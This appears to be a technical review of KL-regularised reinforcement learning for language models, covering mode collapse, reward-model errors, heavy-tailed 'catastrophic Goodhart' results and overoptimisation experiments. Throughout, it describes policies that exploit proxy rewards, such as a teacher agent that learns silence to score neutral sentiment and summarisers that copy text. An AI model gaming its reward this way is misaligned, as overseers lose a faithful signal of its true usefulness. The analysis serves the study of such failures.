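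When outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the policy prefers. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, one good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and a better one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives them equal probability when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy preferred the first output at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10. Both had a substantial share of the probability only when β was close to 0.13.

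The argument about small β and unequal rewards is hard to dispute, but the one about equal rewards depends on what one wants to preserve. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. By that standard, the policy that gives A a probability of 0.90 and B 0.10 is poor, and a reference ratio of 1,000 to 1 would make it much worse. Korbak and colleagues wanted to preserve the distribution that the model already had, and the penalty does that among correct answers.

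The best policy is more likely than the reference policy to find B. Its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so the chance that ten samples include B rises from 10% to 65%. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct answer becomes more likely. Yet Dymetman cites several reports of models that, after RL with verifiable rewards, solve fewer problems than the original model when allowed many attempts. On a prompt the model trained on, with a reliable checker, the objective's optimum can't explain this loss, so some of it must arise during optimization.

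### Forward KL as an alternative

People often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", a contrast that GX-Chen and colleagues trace to fitting a distribution with an inflexible shape. For example, when a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A distribution that can take any shape will match both peaks under either measure.

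They also solved the penalised problem with forward KL in place of reverse KL. The best policy is then

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their reference odds here too, and B still does not gain on A.

When rewards are unequal, the best policy again concentrates as β shrinks. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the total probability of all strategies except the highest-reward one is at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the top strategy's reference probability and Δ is the gap between its reward and the next highest. For the two outputs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the bound at β = 0.01 is 5%.

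However, the policy concentrates much more slowly than under reverse KL. For those two outputs, the formula gives odds of 20 to 1 at β = 0.01, compared with 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. This seems to support *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which calls the type of divergence a neglected key to reducing the loss of diversity.

But the same β gives different strengths of optimisation under forward and reverse KL. In the example with A and B, at β = 0.01, forward KL leaves the wrong answer with a 0.9% probability, while reverse KL leaves it with almost none. Raising β to 0.145 for reverse KL gives the same 0.9%, and the odds in the other example are then only 2 to 1. So in these small examples, reverse KL preserves more variety at an equal error rate. This favours GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction, at least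 for a policy that can represent the optimum.

### Rescaling the reward

If the best policy is too narrow, one can change the reward so that a different policy becomes the best. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it takes the responses whose reward is above a threshold and picks as an anchor, z, the one that the reference policy considers most likely. Each response y above the threshold then receives the reward

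r(z) + β [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ].

The added term exactly offsets the reference policy's preference for z. In the first example, A is the anchor, and B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.22. The best policy then gives A and B a probability of almost exactly 0.5 each.

An ordinary entropy bonus also helps rare answers. If its coefficient equals β, the odds of A to B fall from 9 to 3. But while MARA flattens the distribution only over answers that pass the threshold, an entropy bonus flattens all of it, including the enormous number of nonsensical strings. This is presumably why the entropy-only policy of Ziegler and colleagues wrote gibberish.

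That makes MARA depend heavily on the reward being right. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a high score to a strange string that is e³⁰ times less likely than the anchor under the reference policy. MARA adds 30β to the string's reward, which cancels the penalty that would have discouraged it. The method therefore seems better suited to exact checkers than to learned rewards. *SAGE*, a related method, keeps the reference policy but reshapes it according to the model's uncertainty, on the grounds that removing it can let models exploit flaws in the reward.

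GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, across a range of β values and random seeds. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

The test is better evidence for the remedy than for the explanation. Because the rewards were equal, the optimal penalised policy would have kept the original model's odds between 1 and 2. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model favoured, and this may be because it favoured 1 very strongly. But a run that settled on 2 cannot be approaching the optimal policy, which would still favour 1.

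On open-ended questions scored by a reward model, the gains were smaller. Ten responses from the original model contained 4.0 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 after standard training, 4.1 with MARA and 4.6 with MARA and forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the last figure stands out. A measure of how much the responses differed in meaning fell by a similar amount under all the methods. In a drug-design task, MARA found 1,235 molecules above a high reward threshold, compared with 1,098 for the baseline, but it did little to increase their structural variety.

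### When the model cannot represent the best policy

So far the policy could be any distribution, but a real language model has a fixed architecture. Dymetman argues that this reintroduces a strong pressure to collapse. As β approaches zero with rewards of 0 and 1, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with all wrong answers removed and the other probabilities scaled up. In the example, the filtered model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. To reproduce a filtered model, a language model must get the probabilities right at every branching point of every correct answer, which is far harder than memorising one correct answer.

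The penalty gives the filtered model, which is the harder solution, only a slight advantage. The filtered model is log(1/0.10) = 2.30 nats from the reference policy, and a policy that always answers A is log(1/0.09) = 2.41 nats away. Both are always correct, so at β = 0.1 the filtered model scores higher by about 0.01, a hundredth of the reward for one correct answer. At β = 0.001 the difference is 0.0001. If the varied policy makes even slightly more mistakes than the repetitive one, it scores lower.

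Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The policy was a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token could not depend directly on the first. The reference policy had no such restriction and was correct about 35% of the time. Dymetman computed all gradients exactly, which rules out sampling noise as a cause.

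| β | What the trained policy produced |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 with probability 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%) and 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model gives about half of its probability to the six correct sequences that the policy had dropped by β = 0.2. Other bigram policies come much closer to the filtered model but are less accurate, and the one with the lowest forward KL divergence from it is correct only 39% of the time. The move from nine sequences to three therefore reflects a trade-off that the architecture forces between accuracy and closeness to the filtered model.

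The collapse from three sequences to one needs a different explanation. A bigram policy can begin with any token and then repeat it, which makes it correct every time. With suitable weights on 000, 111 and 222, it is also closer to the reference policy than a policy that produces only 000, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every β. Gradient ascent missed this better solution. Dymetman also reports that a policy flexible enough to represent the filtered model still collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so collapse depends on the path that training takes as well as on which policy is optimal.

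### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that route. They considered a policy with one adjustable number per outcome, trained by exact gradient ascent in very small steps and without a penalty. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), then

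d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its own probability, so a common outcome gains on an equally good rare one. In the example with A and B, the average reward at the start is 0.1 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.9. The push on A is 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the push on B is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If we follow the equation until the wrong answer's probability is down to 1%, the odds of A to B grow from 9 to about 240. B's probability first rises from 1% to about 2%, then falls to 0.4%. This could explain why a trained model finds fewer solutions than the original, which the optimum could not explain.

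Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty merely "opposes this pressure". Their theorem does not cover the penalised objective, but the same calculation shows why the penalty can be weak. With a penalty, B's advantage is calculated from its penalised reward, which increases as B becomes rarer. A tenfold fall in B's probability adds only 2.3β to this reward, while the factor p_B that multiplies the advantage shrinks tenfold. The pull back towards the reference policy therefore weakens as B disappears. In a real run it may vanish, because the policy is trained on samples and B no longer appears in them.

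*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for exact gradients. A policy can come close to the highest possible reward only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty allows the probability of optimal responses to fall sharply. The penalty strongly counteracts this fall only after the probability has dropped exponentially. The probability can fall this way even if the reference policy gave the optimal responses a reasonable probability.

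Korbak and colleagues claim that the penalty preserves diversity. This is therefore true of the optimal policy when good answers have equal rewards. When rewards are unequal, it depends on β, and they acknowledge that their Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing such settings. They also treat choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate problems. The algebra behind their claim covers only the target, and training can end far from it.

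Some remedies change the learning signal. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also attributes collapse to an objective that favours no correct answer over another, combined with training that amplifies small initial differences. It adds a term that pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all correct answers. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome among the responses sampled for the same prompt, so common outcomes lose their advantage. In their idealised model, the probabilities become proportional to the rewards, so A and B would get 0.5 each.

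They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and kept a KL penalty towards the pretrained model in every run. A standard algorithm with only this penalty missed most of the valid solutions. Their method raised the share found from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% in a task on Boolean programs.

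Making probabilities proportional to reward suits a checker that returns 0 or 1. It would suit a graded reward less well, because a hundred mediocre outputs with a reward of 0.1 each would together get ten times the probability of one excellent output with a reward of 1. The method also needs a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome, which is easy for a number or a molecule but much harder for an essay.

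## What the mathematics says about reward errors

A reward model's training loss depends only on how it scores the responses that labelers compared. Its scores for anything else are extrapolations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the mistake will show only when a policy writes answers longer than any in the data.

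Fitting the reward model more carefully does not prevent these errors. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with four possible responses. In one version, the reference policy gives a safe response a probability of 50%, two rare responses 5% each and a worthless one 40%. The safe response is worth 0.5. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and only the labels can show which. If labelers compare ten pairs of samples, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, so the reward model may score the two rare responses the wrong way round.

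A KL limit restricts how much probability the policy can move to responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If the reward model's training data came from the reference policy, it contains few examples of these responses. But the restriction is loose, because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the reference policy produces some output once in a billion samples. A policy can give that output half of its probability with a KL of only 9.7 nats. At 18 nats, the KL of the smaller of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisation policies, it could give that output 89%. KL limits of this size therefore do not guarantee that a policy keeps to responses the reference policy often produces. How much harm that does depends on the reward model's errors.

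### When more optimisation still helps

Write the proxy reward of a response as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's responses. Gao and colleagues show that responses with proxy reward u then have an average true value of

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

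If the true value V and the error X have equal variance, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value. If X has three times the variance of V, the share is a quarter. True value always rises with proxy reward, but by a smaller amount.

The same holds for the best policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(U/β) and rescales. This factor is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, exp(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy reaches the same true value as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. If both variances are 1, the best policy at β = 0.5 gains 4 in proxy reward and 2 in true value, with a KL divergence of 4 nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.25, it gains 8 in proxy reward and 4 in true value, with a KL divergence of 16 nats. A perfect reward model would give the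 same true gains with half the KL, so the only harm from the errors is the extra KL.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state this more generally. Suppose V and X are independent and light-tailed (defined below), U has a continuous distribution and V has no upper limit. Then the best policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. (Strictly, the tails of V and X must fall faster than every exponential curve. With an exponential tail, the penalised objective has no maximum once β is small enough.)

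### Heavy-tailed errors

The picture changes if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values eventually become more likely than under any exponentially falling curve. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. Other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal, the exponential and anything bounded. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, while a Student's t variable with three degrees of freedom, which has a similar bell shape, does so about once in a thousand.

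Take the output with a reference probability of one in a billion again, and suppose the policy moves 1% of its probability there. The cost is

0.01 ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.15 nats.

If the reward model gives that output a score of 10,000, the average reward rises by 100, and at β = 0.1 the KL penalty subtracts 0.015. The policy behaves as before 99% of the time, so its average true value hardly changes unless that output is extremely good or bad.

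Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target average proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average reward. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t rises. Here is the calculation for a power law with P(U > x) = x⁻³ and c = 100, which raises the average reward by more than 100 in every row:

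| Threshold t | Reference probability of scoring above t | Probability under the new policy | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001% | 0.00004 |

If the tail were exponential, with P(U > x) = e⁻ˣ, the KL divergence would stay near 100 nats however high the threshold, but it would keep rising with the threshold if the tail were normal.

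A companion theorem shows that if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy's gain in V shrinks to zero as its KL divergence does. Together, the two results show that some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but are no more useful than the model before RL. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This result does not require V and X to be independent. It applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a suitable choice of token probabilities can produce any distribution over texts.

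The same problem can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of the kept responses falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high proxy reward is then almost always due to an extreme error on an ordinary response.

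### How likely this is in practice

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. An RL run learns only from the responses it samples. Ziegler and colleagues' main runs used 2 million continuations, and that many samples from the reference policy would have a 0.2% chance of including a one-in-a-billion output. The policy could still reach such an output gradually, through a series of somewhat more common outputs with rising scores. Kwa and colleagues themselves expect that, under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL would probably both keep growing, so true value could grow too. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did. In those runs, a policy can still increase its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it loses little reward by giving up some quality elsewhere.

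"Catastrophic Goodhart" examines the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens harder to interpret, but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light tail.

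Samples of this size provide little information about one-in-a-billion outputs, so the team also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that raising its probability to 1% would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while average reward would rise by only 0.026. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary samples would use the same KL. This is decent evidence that the reward model has no exploit that yields an enormous reward for little KL, though the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

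The reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of true value as well as light-tailed, so light tails alone do not make a reward model safe. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with variance 1. The reward model scores responses worth more than 1 or less than −1 exactly right, but adds normal noise with variance 4 to the scores of those in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to the responses in between, so selecting for ever higher scores never brings average true value much above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in experiments (described in the next section), although the reward models in those experiments may also have had heavier tails.

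Capping the reward rules out unlimited gains, and a checker that returns only 0 or 1 caps it automatically. But when β is small, an exploit can dominate the policy without a huge score. Suppose every ordinary response scores 0.5, and an output that the reference model produces one time in a billion wrongly scores 1. At β = 0.02, the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of that output by e²⁵, which makes it 72 times as likely as all other responses combined. Capping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent rewarded on clipped profits would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

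They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked. That seems right, because the proofs show that the penalty's protection depends on properties of the reward model that it does nothing to ensure.

### Changes in probability and changes in consequences

KL divergence measures how much probabilities change, regardless of the consequences. Raising a word's probability from 1% to 50% adds 1.6 nats, whether the word is part of a greeting or the dose of a drug. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

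Small changes can also accumulate when each action affects the situation the next one faces. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The true reward measured the patients' health, while the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the original policy's, but its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

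Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state, or each combination of state and action. In the glucose task, the original policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training with no penalty lowered it to −599. With a KL penalty on actions, the best setting gave −73.4, so training gained nothing. With a KL penalty on the occupancy of states and actions, the best setting gave −48.9, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

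This remedy makes no difference in ordinary RLHF, where the model writes one response and the episode ends, because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent there. It could matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The remedy is harder to apply because nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The remedy also doesn't avoid the heavy-tail problem, since Kwa and colleagues point out that their result applies to KL between occupancy measures too.

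### Chi-squared penalties

Another approach is to penalise large probability ratios more heavily. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1.

Moving 1% of the probability to the one-in-a-billion output makes that output ten million times as likely. The resulting KL divergence is 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100,000.

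The main argument for χ² is that it controls how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the bound in a few lines. Let e(y) be the error on response y, and suppose the reward model's training responses came from the reference policy. The policy's average error equals the reference policy's average of e(y) π(y)/π_ref(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

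|E_π[e]| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)) × √(E_ref[e²]).

Suppose the reward model is wrong by 10,000 on the one-in-a-billion output and right everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error on the training distribution is only 0.32. Under the policy that moves 1% of its probability to that output, the reward model's average error is 100, the largest value the bound allows. Limiting χ² to 1 would have kept the average error below 0.45.

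Some implementations instead clip each sample's log-ratio to reduce noise. With a clipping limit of 5, the same exploit would add 0.04 nats to the measured KL instead of 0.15. Tang and colleagues show that more data does not remove the error that clipping introduces into the objective.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a related guarantee from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the original policy. With gains measured in standard deviations,

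true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

If the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 1, true reward is certain to improve once proxy reward has gained more than 0.6 standard deviations.

Huang and colleagues use a mixture of χ² and KL divergence as the penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the mixture, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the four-response case with the wrong reward model, the KL-penalised policy at this β puts 94% of its probability on the bad rare response and has an average true reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. The policy trained with the mixed penalty puts 26% on the bad response and has an average true reward of 0.36.

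As with forward KL, comparing penalties at the same β exaggerates the difference between them. Raising β to 0.5 brings the KL policy in this example to 0.33, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which the KL policy fails at every value of β.

Their experiment shows a similar pattern. It compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and has a KL penalty built into its loss. They used each method to train a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. At β = 0.05, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons after one pass over the data and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At β = 0.005, the new method won 51.6% after four passes and DPO won 0.5%. The stricter penalty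 greatly reduced the harm from poorly chosen settings but hardly improved the best result.

Laidlaw and colleagues found much the same in RLHF with PPO, using a larger reward model to supply the true reward. The original policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. At their best settings, the KL penalty reached 16.81 and the χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the KL scores across five runs (0.27). In the glucose task, switching from KL to χ² mattered far less than measuring the divergence over occupancy instead of actions.

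A stricter penalty also holds back good responses that are rare. Suppose the only correct answer to a problem has a reference probability of 0.1%, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the correct answer 96% of the time under the KL penalty but 0.9% of the time under the mixed penalty. Lowering β would help but would also weaken the protection against reward errors.

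The guarantees still depend on the reward model being accurate on the data it was trained on, which pairwise labels cannot directly confirm. A stricter divergence would not have stopped Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers from copying, because the labelers had preferred summaries that copied.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family with an adjustable order. It equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2 and becomes KL as the order approaches 1. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps expected reward finite for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), even when θ is below 1 and the tail is heavy. The theorem doesn't cover power laws, which fall more slowly. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher orders brought proxy and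 true reward closer together than KL did. For KL, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees when noise is light-tailed and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

### Penalties towards an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions the assumption, made so far, that staying close to the reference policy is safe, because a language model only imitates the people who wrote its training text. Learning to predict text keeps only the forward KL from people to model small, so the model can still give a little probability to things people never do. RL can then make those things more likely. A policy can therefore be close to the model in KL while its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

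Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts human behaviour, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then starts maximising reward. Both fit the past data equally well. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the imitator must give the switch a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ). Making the switch therefore adds about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to a policy's KL divergence, and does so only once. The policy can then pursue near-maximal reward indefinitely without increasing the divergence further, even if no human would ever behave that way. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

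Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the team tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. An agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral wrote those replies and also served as the reference policy. With a fixed β, the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a good strategy or never learned anything, so the team set a strict KL budget for the whole conversation.

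With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation has fallen silent. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

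Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from a human's than from Mixtral's. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total KL.

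The experiment supports the idea that a policy can switch to a simple pattern and stay there with little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the strategies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. Silence is also a mild failure compared with the loss of human control that motivates their paper.

"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes keeping the KL limit and changing the reference policy. Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because the policy could move a fixed amount of probability to the highest-reward action, however unlikely that action was under the reference policy. The proposed reference policy imitates a human demonstrator. It considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among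 them, an action the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero, and any finite KL limit rules it out. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, and one that avoids everything a human might never do would also miss good ideas that no human would have had.

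## Experiments on reward hacking with a known true reward

The theorems about reward errors show that a policy can gain proxy reward without becoming more useful, even while staying close to the reference policy, but they don't show how often ordinary training finds such a policy. Measuring this with human labelers would be expensive, because they would have to judge responses from many stages of many runs. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of the labelers.

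### A reward model in place of people

Their gold reward was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held back a tenth of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Since the policy never trained on gold scores, the team could use those scores at every stage to see where the two rewards diverged.

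The team optimised with PPO, using no KL penalty except in a single set of runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights alone and selects the response with the highest proxy score out of n. Increasing n strengthens the optimisation and raises the KL divergence, from 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 to 10 nats at n = 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000 it chose a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. (Single prompts are noisy, and the trend is much smoother when averaged over many.)

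So the gold model scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, though few people would prefer it. The design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which has its own faults. Both are reward models built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that the comparison can't reveal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want.

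### The rise and fall of gold reward

In nearly every run, gold reward first rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Simple curves fit the gold reward well when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β_c d)

RL: R(d) = d (α − β_c log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, in standard deviations. The constants α and β_c are fitted separately for each method and are unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. The square root is a natural scale for RL because, without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

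The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. There is less evidence for the RL curve. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate for very small amounts of training.

To find the peak of the RL curve, set its derivative to zero:

α − β_c log d − β_c = 0, so d = exp(α/β_c − 1).

With invented values of α = 0.6 and β_c = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55 nats, where it reaches 0.2 × 7.4 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations. It falls back to zero at d = e³ ≈ 20, or about 403 nats of KL divergence.

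The curve has the same shape around its peak for all values of the constants. If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the gain is x(1 − log x) times the peak gain. A policy that stops at half the ideal KL gets 95% of the possible gain, and one that goes to twice the ideal KL still gets 92%. At four times the ideal KL it gets 61%, and at 7.4 times there is no gain. If this curve holds, a developer needs only a rough idea of where to stop, but a run that goes on much too long can lose all of the gain.

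With a better proxy, the gold reward peaks at a much higher KL. In RL, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β_c fell steadily as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering β_c from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 to 403 nats and doubles its height to 3.0. More training data also helped, provided the comparisons were new. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, but training on 8,000 different comparisons was much better. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

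The gold reward rose and then fell at much larger KL divergences under RL than under best-of-n, as Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation runs had suggested. At equal proxy reward the two methods were much more similar, although RL's peak gold reward was somewhat higher.

### What the penalty changed

In their runs with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, β, and used a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised run but the same gold reward.

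Without a penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy keeps growing during training, for example from 10 to 20 to 50 nats, while the gold reward rises and then falls. With a penalty, the divergence grows more slowly and levels off. If it levels off at 20 nats, the gold reward is the same as that of the unpenalised run at 20 nats. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the unpenalised run early. This is consistent with the poor ratings of InstructGPT models trained with β = 0, if those runs went on for too long.

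The higher proxy reward would be expected from the objective, because the best penalised policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL. The penalty therefore discourages drift that doesn't raise the proxy reward. In these runs, however, the extra proxy reward came with no matching gain in gold reward. The gap between the two rewards was wider with the penalty than without it, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have been more misled.

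Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They mostly used default PPO settings and tested the penalty on one pair of model sizes. PPO's clipping also slowed the drift of their unpenalised run. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

A more recent experiment with the same design supports these results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, scoring responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest judge that scored responses without reasoning first, at β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs ended in similar reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold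 score but didn't prevent it.

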